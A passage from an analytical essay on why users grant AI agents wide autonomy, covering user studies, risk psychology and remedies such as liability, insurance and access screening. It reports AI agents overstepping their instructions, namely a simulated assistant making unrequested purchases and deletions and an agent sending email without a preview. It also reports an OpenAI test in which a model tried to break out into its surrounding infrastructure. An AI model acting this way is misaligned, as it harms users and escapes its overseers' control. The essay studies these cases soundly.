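Consistency across tasks is the weakest of these tests. If people carried the same appetite for risk from task to task but made a fresh error each time, the correlation between one person's scores on two equally risky tasks would be τ²/(σ² + τ²), so a correlation of 0.5 would mean that appetite and error contributed equally to the variation in scores. But errors can persist too, since somebody who trusts machines in general will underestimate the risk of every task. Appetite may also vary more between tasks than this assumes. Ericson and colleagues cite studies that found people's attitudes to risk less consistent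 than expected between, for example, health insurance and car insurance.

### An experiment that would separate them

A good experiment would separately measure how risky people think an agent is and how much risk they are willing to take, then change one of the two for a randomly chosen group. Researchers could first run an agent on a job several hundred times to find out how often it fails, then give 1,000 developers the same job and the same agent.

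The researchers would ask people to estimate the chance that the agent damages something, and the likely cost, before showing them the settings, and would pay a bonus for accurate answers. They would ask first because people who have already chosen full auto-approve may report a low risk to justify that choice. Manski suggests letting people give a range when they are unsure, which would also reveal users who have hardly thought about the question.

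To measure appetite for risk, the researchers would offer the same trade without the agent. A participant could skip half an hour of tedious checking by accepting, say, a 4% chance of losing most of their pay, with a computer making the draw. Because the participant knows the probability, a bad estimate can't affect the answer. Repeating the offer at different probabilities would show where each person stops accepting. The money has to be real because people are much bolder with imaginary stakes.

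Then half of the participants, chosen at random, would learn the agent's measured failure rate. The other half would read an equally long message about something unrelated to risk, such as the agent's speed. This comparison is necessary because any message might make people look at a default they had never examined. Everyone would then state their estimate again, choose a setting and do the job with real money at stake. A second random split could decide whether a participant bears all of any loss or only a quarter, with the rest taken from another participant's pay.

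If V* is −1 and the total variance is 2, about 24% of the uninformed group would grant autonomy. In the informed group, the share would be close to zero if users differ only in their estimates, 16% if error and appetite vary equally, and 24% if users differ only in appetite. With 500 people in each group, a fall from 24% to 16% would be about three times its standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance.

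The second set of estimates is essential for interpreting an unchanged setting. If people's estimates move to the true figure and their settings stay the same, the likely reason is their appetite for risk. If their estimates don't move, they didn't believe the information, and an unchanged setting isn't evidence about their appetite.

The experiment would be much better at explaining typical users than extreme ones. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about one from the boldest 0.1%, so the researchers would also need to recruit people who have run agents with full auto-approve for months. They would still miss most people like D, who have little reason to sign up and even less to answer honestly. Evidence about their intent has to come from investigations of misuse, such as Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign.

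## What studies of users show about misjudgement and learning

Existing studies of agent users offer some evidence on whether people who allow risky actions have misjudged them, and on whether experience and information make users' choices more alike. Some of the studies record what people approved or regretted, and the largest dataset comes from a company's logs, which can't show what users believed. An experiment that measured each user's risk estimate and risk appetite, and then changed one of them, would do most to explain why some people grant wide autonomy, but none of these studies does that.

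### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

In August 2026, Yan tested how well people who don't work in software can keep an agent to its instructions. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it tidied their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants read a plain description of each action, with nothing to mark it as overreach.

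Yan compared three permission designs. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another group of 44, an AI model had already cleared eight of the necessary actions, and people decided on the other ten. The remaining 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. They told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and looking at private information.

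| | Approve every action | Model clears some first | Write your own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan found that people's own rules protected them least of the three designs. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by a model, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

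So much overreach got through because most of the rules only postponed the decision until a permission prompt appeared. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 prohibited the action and 10 allowed it. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. Of the 245 overreach actions the rule-writers faced, their rules blocked 31, let 15 run automatically and sent the other 199 to prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for all but 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

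### Error, consent or low stakes

Some of these approvals look like mistakes. Before the day began, participants answered questions about hypothetical cases, such as an assistant that decides to buy an add-on nobody asked for. Rule-writers later received 56 prompts to approve overreach of a kind they had said should never happen, and approved 24. Seventeen of the 35 did this at least once. But they may have changed their minds when the vague "optional add-on" became something specific, such as $12 of travel insurance.

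Many people probably wanted what they approved. Yan measured overreach against what the user had asked for, and people are often happy to get something they didn't ask for. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm the flight said yes, as did 88% of those asked to approve each action. In every group, people were least willing to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, so they weren't approving blindly.

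The simulation also gave people little reason to refuse. Nobody actually paid for the lounge pass or lost a timesheet, so the loss L in the rule for granting autonomy was close to zero. A participant who approved everything may have been sensibly indifferent to an imaginary loss, and might have refused the same request if their own bank account had been at stake.

Sincere consent and low stakes don't explain why the permission design mattered, because the groups saw the same descriptions and risked the same imaginary money. If people had settled views about lounge passes and bank records, each group would have approved them about equally often. But excluding the phone call to the airport, participants asked about each action approved 32% of overreach prompts, while those who wrote rules approved 61%.

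Part of that gap comes from selection, because the strictest rule-writers had said "never" and so received no prompt. But selection can't explain all of it, because across all 245 overreach actions, including those their rules blocked, the rule-writers let 60% through, compared with 40% for the people who reviewed every action. (Yan added more rule-writers after the random assignment had finished, but the gap was 25 points among those assigned at random.) The rule-writers weren't rushing either, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the other group.

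So some of these approvals depended on how the question came up, which neither a stable willingness to take risks nor a stable estimate of the risk would predict. Someone who has told an assistant to ask first may feel they have already dealt with the danger, and may take the assistant's request as proof that the arrangement works. They would then be misjudging their own future vigilance rather than the agent. Yan's study can't test this explanation because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

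Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, even though the designs blocked different amounts of overreach. This doesn't prove that they misjudged their protection, since someone who approves a lounge pass does control that purchase. At the end, Yan listed the actions that had gone through and asked participants whether each was fine or not what they had wanted. Analysing those answers would separate mistakes from consent better than approval rates can.

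### Regret when nothing went wrong

People can say afterwards whether they wish they had stopped an action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, which none of the students had used before. The students looked up a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, emailed a professor, compared internship offers, planned a two-day schedule and checked which file to submit for an assignment. After each task they rated the result and how much they would have wanted the agent to ask before acting, both from 1 to 5.

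| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing the professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning the schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking the submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret". They argue that students were reacting to the agent acting without authorisation rather than to bad work, since most thought the email was adequate or good. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

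The evidence doesn't clearly separate regret from error. The email task had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the discomfort may have come from the quality of the email. The agent also hadn't clearly overstepped its instructions, because the task was to draft and send the message. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought there should be a safeguard, "Simply because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

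That student expected the agent to pause before sending, and it didn't. Yue had made much the same mistake with her inbox. Neither mistake was about how often the agent fails. A user can know exactly how likely an agent is to write a bad email and still grant wide autonomy by accident, because they don't know which steps it will take without them. In the rule for granting autonomy, this error would raise the true p. A preview of the agent's next action would correct the error, but a warning about its accuracy wouldn't.

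Before they started, 15 of the 20 students had already listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without asking, so the students didn't choose how much autonomy to give it. The experiment therefore shows how people react to wide autonomy, not why they grant it. The sample was also small, with 20 students from one university. They all did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account.

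Students agreed closely that the agent should ask before emailing a professor (standard deviation 0.81) and disagreed much more about the other four tasks (1.27 to 1.47), which fits the earlier evidence about stakes. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since the email ratings averaged 4.65 and had little room to spread upwards. Another possible reason is that people differ least about autonomy when an action reaches somebody else and can't be taken back.

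### Whether bold people see less risk or mind it less

Psychologists have studied the difference between perceiving risk and tolerating it for much longer than AI agents have existed. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*, asked people how likely they were to do various risky things, such as gambling at a casino or going bungee jumping. They also asked how risky each activity seemed and how much benefit people expected from it. They then fitted an equation:

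likelihood of doing it = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The coefficient b measures a person's attitude to the risk they perceive, and is negative for most people. Suppose that a is 0.6, b is −0.5 and c is 3, and that two people both expect a benefit of 4. If one puts the risk at 2 and the other at 5, the equation gives likelihoods of 4.4 and 2.9. The first person's likelihood is higher because they perceive less risk, though both have the same attitude to it. If they had perceived the same risk but had different values of b, the gap would have come from their attitudes.

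Weber and colleagues found that people who took risks in one area of life were often cautious in another, and that women were more cautious than men in every area except social risks. Both patterns were associated mainly with differences in the benefits and risks people perceived, rather than in b. Similarly, Weber and Hsee (1998) found in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Risk Perception, but Cross-Cultural Similarities in Attitudes Towards Perceived Risk* that Chinese respondents would pay more than Americans for the same risky investments, mostly because they saw the investments as less risky.

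If agent users are similar, much of their apparent willingness to take risks will turn out to be a belief that the risks are small. The developers who told Choudhuri and colleagues that they were comfortable with risk may have said so partly because they see little danger. *Delegating or Doing?* cites a framework for handing tasks to machines in which trust predicted people's choices more strongly than risk did, which is consistent with this explanation.

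In a later study by two of the same researchers, *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) Scale for Adult Populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) found that risk-taking varied about seven times as much within a person, from one area of life to another, as it did between people. This complicates the idea that a bold person is bold everywhere. But in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni, Mata and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and found a general factor that stayed fairly stable over time. It appeared in what people said about themselves and how often they took real risks, but hardly at all in laboratory tasks. Together with the German survey described earlier, this is good evidence that some people are generally bolder, although it doesn't establish whether they see less risk or mind it less.

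How much people like something can also affect how risky they say it is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) gave people information about only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Learning that a technology had large benefits tended to make it seem less risky, although people had been told nothing about its risk. Someone may therefore report that an agent is low risk because they like what it does for them. Perceived risk would then be partly a result of wanting to use the agent, and the equation would overstate how much beliefs about risk explain the autonomy people give.

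Weber and colleagues explained average differences between men and women and between areas of life, but the question here is why two similar developers give an agent different amounts of autonomy on the same task. Also, a developer who perceives less risk isn't necessarily misjudging it, since some tasks really are safer.

These studies suggest that agent users often allow actions that they ruled out beforehand or are unhappy about afterwards, and that some of this comes from wrong expectations about when the agent will stop or how carefully they will check it. None of the studies compared users' estimates of how often an agent fails with its measured failure rate, so none can show that the boldest users have underestimated the risk.

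### What happens to autonomy as people use an agent more

If misjudgement were the main reason for boldness, users' settings should become more alike with experience, because bold users would see failures and become more careful, while nervous users would see few and relax. The largest dataset on this is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's products.

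People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. It says beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic sells the product, and in the same post it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action and says that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The figures come from logs that outsiders can't check, though they may be accurate. Anthropic's reassuring interpretation deserves more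 scrutiny than the figures do.

A higher interruption rate is only weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five most common reasons listed in Anthropic's post. Wu and colleagues found more concern about danger when they asked developers directly. Of those developers, 34% said they had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, but 65% said they had done so because it misunderstood the task.

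Turns also get longer when nobody has to approve anything, which leaves more time to interrupt each one. Anthropic acknowledges that more experienced users may also attempt harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* said of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair, because they interrupt only 9% of turns. A person can interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but an interruption comes too late for some harms, such as a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

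Experienced users did not converge on one setting. By the time users had 750 sessions, the share of sessions using full auto-approve had moved closer to 50%. If everyone were learning the same lesson about the same risk, it would be heading towards 0% or 100%. When the share is 20%, two sessions picked at random have different settings 32% of the time, and when it is 40%, they differ 48% of the time.

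### Learning or selective retention

The rise from 20% to 40% could happen even if no user changed their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 200 always use full auto-approve and 800 never do. If 30% of the first group and about 11% of the second complete 750 sessions, that leaves 60 users who always use it and about 90 who never do, so the share among experienced users is 40%. The share rises because more of the cautious users leave or use the agent too little to reach 750 sessions.

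Retention would have to differ by a factor of about 2.7 to produce the whole rise in this way. That is a large gap, but the people at the far end of Anthropic's curve are unusual. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so no account was more than five months old. Someone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends. That pace would be exhausting for someone who reads every request but easy for someone who leaves agents running unattended.

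Some indirect evidence suggests that users who struggle drop out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how much expertise people showed at the task in about 400,000 sessions. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without a line of code written, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else. Novices also let the agent do less at a time, with each prompt setting off about five actions, against twelve for experts. If novices who give up on a session are also more likely to give up on the product, the remaining users will be people who let the agent do more. However, expertise at a task differs from time spent with the agent, and people who abandon a session may keep using the product.

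That report also suggests a third possibility, that experienced users face less risk. Sessions rated intermediate or above reached a verified success (one backed by evidence such as passing tests) 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Users who have learned to give clear instructions may grant more autonomy because the agent now makes fewer mistakes for them. In that case, the true p has fallen, while their appetite for risk and their accuracy in judging it have not changed.

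New users also had to change Claude Code's old default to get full auto-approve, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have chosen on the first day. Anthropic points out that its user base doubled between January and mid-February, so users with few sessions may be different kinds of people from those who signed up in September.

Anthropic could distinguish between most of these explanations with data it already has, because it can link one person's sessions in Claude Code. It could look at the first 50 sessions of people who went on to reach 750. If about 40% of those early sessions used full auto-approve, the heavy users were inclined to auto-approve from the start and the rise comes from retention. If the figure was about 20%, these people changed their behaviour. Anthropic would still need a survey to find out whether they had changed their estimates of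 the risk, their willingness to take it, or just their patience with approval prompts.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Even if the heavy users did learn from experience, they may have learned the wrong thing, because people who learn about risks by experiencing them treat rare events differently from people who read about them.

One problem in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Some people read the odds. Others saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before making a choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

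Most people sampled too little to learn about the loss. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and may then think there isn't one. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that small samples explained nearly all of the difference, because people's choices fitted the outcomes they had actually seen. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled many such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and found that small samples explained only part of it.

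Turning off permission prompts is a similar gamble, with a small saving on every task and a rare large loss. If an agent causes a serious failure once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that a user gets through n sessions without one is 0.999^n.

| Sessions | Users who have seen no serious failure | Average failure rate seen by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 250 | 78% | 0.45% |
| 750 | 47% | 0.19% |
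| 1,500 | 22% | 0.13% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.11% |

If 0.1% of sessions end in a serious failure, 47% of users will have seen none after 750 sessions. Users who judge the risk only by their own record will put it at zero if they have had no failure, and above 0.1% if they have had one. If full auto-approve saves £10 a session and a serious failure costs £20,000, the expected loss from failures is £20 a session, so a risk-neutral user who knew the failure rate would keep approval prompts on. Users who had seen no failure and relied on their own record would leave them off, and would grow more confident with each week without a failure.

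A careful reasoner would avoid this mistake. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then saw 750 sessions without a failure, would estimate the rate at 1 in 752, or 0.13%, and would turn the prompts back on. That record is useful evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.4%, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from zero. When a failure would cost £20,000, that difference determines whether the prompts are worth keeping on.

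Users learn much more from experience about common failures. If the agent failed seriously once in 100 sessions, only about one user in 1,900 would get through 750 sessions without seeing it. So we should expect experienced users to agree about an agent's everyday mistakes, such as misreading instructions, but to keep disagreeing about disasters. The everyday mistakes are mostly recoverable. In the February 2026 data, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its programming interface were irreversible, so people learn mostly from errors that have little to do with the ones they should fear. Handling small errors successfully may even mislead them, as when Yue's weeks with a toy inbox gave her no idea what would happen with a large one.

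People's reactions to failure make these errors last longer. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the "hot stove effect", in which someone who has an early bad experience stops trying and so never learns that it was bad luck. A user whose agent first wrecks a project in session 20 has seen a 5% failure rate. If they go back to approving every action, they won't see the hundreds of unsupervised sessions that would have lowered their estimate. Users who have been lucky keep running the agent unsupervised, and their estimates stay low until it fails.

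If one serious failure is enough to make people stop, everyone who still uses full auto-approve after 750 sessions has never had one. If asked whether wide autonomy is safe, these users would all say yes, which would be misleading because the users who had failures have already stopped. Luck would also lead some users to overestimate the risk and others to underestimate it. The unilateralist's curse depends on independent errors like these, so pooling users' experience would help. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a thousand users with 750 sessions each would have seen about 750 serious failures in total, enough to estimate the rate closely.

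### Hearing about failures

Users can read about failures that happened to other people. Wu and colleagues found that 73% of the developers they surveyed knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers were also less careful when approving actions, with 70% often approving at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

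Most developers said they were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, unsafe commands and agents with too many permissions. Those who were more concerned were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but no more likely to use safeguards on the agent. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

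This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that bold users just need to be told the facts, because hearing that an incident happened is different from learning how often such incidents happen. A developer who has read about one disaster and had a year of sessions without one could reasonably conclude that disasters are rare without knowing whether that means one in 500 or one in 50,000. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so careless approval may have come before knowledge of incidents. People who approve things without looking are presumably more likely to have an incident to report.

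The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study came closest to sharing the same experience of an agent. All 20 spent 25 to 30 minutes doing the same tasks with the same agent, and 18 of them afterwards thought it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones. A shared experience and a largely shared view that the agent was risky did not lead them to the same decision about using it, though their backgrounds differed and one session is short.

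The usage data therefore support the claim that people who keep using an agent give it more autonomy, but they don't show users converging on one setting. They also don't show how much of the rise comes from learning, or whether the people who learned judged the risk more accurately. The arithmetic suggests that many people will still misjudge the chance of a rare disaster after hundreds of sessions, but nobody has yet checked this by asking experienced users for their estimates.

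## Which remedies work against which reason

Telling users the true failure rate corrects user A's estimate, but users B, C and D already know the rate. They need other remedies, and one that works on B may not work on C or D.

### Pooling judgement to correct an error

Bostrom and colleagues wrote their principle of conformity for people like A, who want what is best for everyone and have misjudged it. In a group where anyone can act alone, the principle has each member become less likely to act, by just enough that the group would stop acting too often if everybody complied. Members can comply in three ways. They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each can revise their own estimate to allow for the fact that their choice matters only if everybody else holds back. Or they can keep their opinions and leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action,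 defy in thought".

Suppose five colleagues can each give an agent write access to a shared live database. Their estimates of the value of this access have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how often the agent gets access when the true value is −1 and when it is +1.

| How the group decides | Harmful access granted | Useful access granted |
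|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One colleague, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Averaging does best because errors in opposite directions cancel. Giving the decision to one person removes the group's tilt towards acting but doesn't improve anyone's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, and admit that it offers no protection against that person's own mistakes. They have more hope for votes and for institutions that people already respect. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research (which combines genetic material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until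 a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

Agent users who never meet can read the same published failure rate, but it has to fit their own task, and few published rates do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted AI models to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task they had been set. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these figures don't describe normal use, and a developer who wants an agent to tidy a website can't use either of them to estimate p. Incident reports can explain how a failure happened, such as how the software came to drop Summer Yue's instruction to wait. But readers will misjudge how often failures happen unless the reports also give the number of sessions that went well.

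People could revise their own estimates more easily if the settings menu showed how many colleagues had decided against wide autonomy. Most of Esponda and Vespa's participants reasoned correctly once they could see the other votes, so a line such as "3 of the 40 people with access to this database allow unprompted changes" might help. That count would be weak evidence if most of the 40 had never opened the menu.

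Deferring to others could mean requiring a second opinion before a risky grant of autonomy. If the grant's true value is −1, a single user wrongly approves it 16% of the time. If a colleague who hasn't heard the user's view must also agree, this falls to 2.5%, but approval of a grant worth +1 also falls, from 84% to 71%.

These measures have limits even for people like A. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information takes time, that members of a group can't always identify one another, and that people often still disagree after a full briefing. Second opinions and votes also don't correct a bias that everyone in the group shares.

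These measures don't work on B and C, who have no error to correct. A vote could even make things worse. Twenty freelancers in B's position would all vote for full auto-approve, because each gains £30 a night while a client bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues saw this difficulty and suggested that it may be better to poll everyone an action affects, which here would include the clients. A cautious colleague with a veto could stop C, but wouldn't change C's opinion of the risk.

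### Making the user pay for the damage

If B also had to pay the client's £1,500, B's expected loss would rise from £20 to £80, and B would turn the prompts back on without learning anything new about the risk.

Liability deters users according to their own estimate of the risk, so it deters too little when they underestimate it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a £10,000 loss, and the user must pay all of it. The expected cost is £100. A user who believes the chance is 0.1% expects to lose only £10, and will grant wide autonomy for any benefit above that. Multiplying the damages by ten would correct this user's choice, but it would also raise the expected cost to £1,000 for a user with accurate beliefs, deterring them from uses worth up to £900 more than the expected loss. A court can't set a different multiple for each user because it can't see what each one believed.

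Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzed two other ways in which liability loses force. The injured party may never sue, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to its source, and the person responsible may not have enough money to pay. Someone with assets y who faces a probability q of being sued for a harm h therefore expects to pay only

p × q × (the smaller of h and y)

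If the user in the example has £4,000 and there is an even chance that the victim sues, the user's expected payment is 1% × 50% × £4,000, or £20. A user who believes the risk is 0.1% expects to pay £2. On its own, correcting the belief raises that to £20, and making sure that the victim can always collect in full raises it to £10. Both remedies are needed to raise it to the true £100.

Having to pay for the damage doesn't change C's mind, but a large enough penalty on top would. If C had to pay an extra £1,000 after a failure, the result would be £50 − 0.5 × 4% × £3,000, or −£10. C discounts the penalty too, so it has to be twice as large to have the same effect as it would on a neutral user.

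Compulsory insurance would avoid both kinds of discount by replacing an uncertain loss with a fixed premium. Suppose developers had to insure against an agent's damage before turning off the prompts, and the insurer charged the true expected loss of £80. A might think the premium too high and C might be happy to go without cover, but both would have to weigh £80 against a benefit of £50. The table shows each developer's result under the rule for granting autonomy.

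| User | Now | Learns the true 4% | Pays the whole loss | Both | Must buy insurance for £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +£30 | −£30 | +£30 | −£30 | −£30 |
| B | +£30 | +£30 | −£30 | −£30 | −£30 |
| C | +£10 | +£10 | +£10 | +£10 | −£30 |
| D | +£130 | +£130 | +£50 | +£50 | no cover for deliberate damage |

The insurer would have to know how often agents fail at that developer's kind of work, which few people now know. A fully insured developer would also have little reason to keep backups, so the insurer would need to check for them or cover only part of each loss.

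### Limits that bind whatever the user believes

A limit on what an agent can do works whether users misjudge the risk or willingly accept it. If an employer's systems prevent an agent from changing the live database until a fresh backup exists, the same restriction applies to a user who believes the chance of failure is 1% and to one who knows it is 4% and doesn't mind. Laws, company rules and restrictions that the maker builds into the product can all have this effect.

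Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between the two approaches. Liability has the advantage when the people taking a risk know more about it than the authorities do, and regulation when those people couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone.

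In the 1983 model's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and precautions make an accident less likely. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are spread across parties and must set one standard for all. The best standard is $86.12 of precautions, which is right for a party that could do $55,000 of harm. It makes parties that could do less harm spend too much and lets those that could do more spend too little. Shavell compared this standard with liability under three combinations of a party's assets and its risk of being sued.

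| Assets | Chance of being sued | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When a standard and liability are both in force, the standard can be lower, because the parties that could do the most harm take extra precautions to avoid paying damages. In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to prompt those precautions, so liability adds nothing.

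Shavell then supposed that the parties know their own circumstances, while the regulator knows a further amount of harm, common to everyone, that the parties can only guess at. If they guess too low, they take too little care even when fully liable, and the standard should rise to compensate. In the example with $80,000 of assets, the parties expect the common part to be $10,000. The best standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the common part is $20,000. If it is zero, they are already careful enough and there should be no standard.

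Knowledge about the risks of agents is divided in much the same way. Anthropic or OpenAI can count failures across millions of sessions, but neither knows whether a given folder holds a client's live website or a spare copy. The user knows that but has seen only a handful of failures. So the model supports a modest limit, set by whoever has the failure data, with liability to make users take more care when more is at stake. It assumes that the regulator's information is accurate and can't simply be passed on, which Shavell justified by the complexity of some risks. If a maker can explain the risk in a sentence, it should do that before setting a limit.

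### Screening people who intend harm

None of this reliably stops D. Having to pay for the damage cancels out D's pleasure in causing it, but D still gains the £50 of saved time. Hostile users also tend to be hard to trace or beyond the reach of the victim's courts, as a foreign state's hackers usually are, so q in Shavell's formula is close to zero. Limits on unsupervised action don't help much either, because if the agent has to ask before deleting the client's files, D will say yes.

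The remaining option is to restrict who can use the dangerous capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model generally but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. People who defend computer systems would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra would refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judged higher risk.

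OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In the company's own test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so it makes sense that OpenAI didn't rely on refusals alone. Monitoring across conversations makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

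Screening also shuts out honest people. Suppose a million people apply for a capability and 100 of them mean harm. A good screening process might reject 90% of the hostile applicants and 5% of the honest ones, turning away about 50,000 honest people to stop 90 hostile ones. That is worthwhile only if a hostile user would do more than about 550 times as much harm as an honest user suffers by being refused. A hostile user is very unlikely to do that much harm with permission to tidy a website overnight, but quite plausibly could with the ability to break into well-protected systems. This is a good reason to restrict that capability and leave the rest of the model open.

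OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and has since widened access in stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more specialised model on 5 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), it went first to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them, with additional identity and account checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France and Germany among the organisations that use its cyber models. The Vanguard USA also reports that security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) with the safeguards removed. If so, screening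 may deter casual attackers but also hold back defenders, while determined attackers use open-weight models instead. How much this matters depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind.

Passing a background check is little evidence that someone judges risk well. An analyst at a national cyber agency can be as overconfident about an agent as Summer Yue was. OpenAI treats unauthorized actions by the model as a separate danger from misuse, and uses automated monitors that can pause a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while in other products the task stops.

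### When the remedy doesn't fit

Accurate information can lead some users to take more risk. Suppose a developer has C's appetite for risk, a λ of 0.5, and believes that the agent fails on 9% of nights. The weighted loss is 0.5 × 9% × £2,000, or £90, so the developer keeps the prompts on. If the developer learns that the true figure is 4%, the weighted loss falls to £40 and the developer switches to wide autonomy, which the overestimate had been preventing. The developer and the client together are then £30 a night worse off on average.

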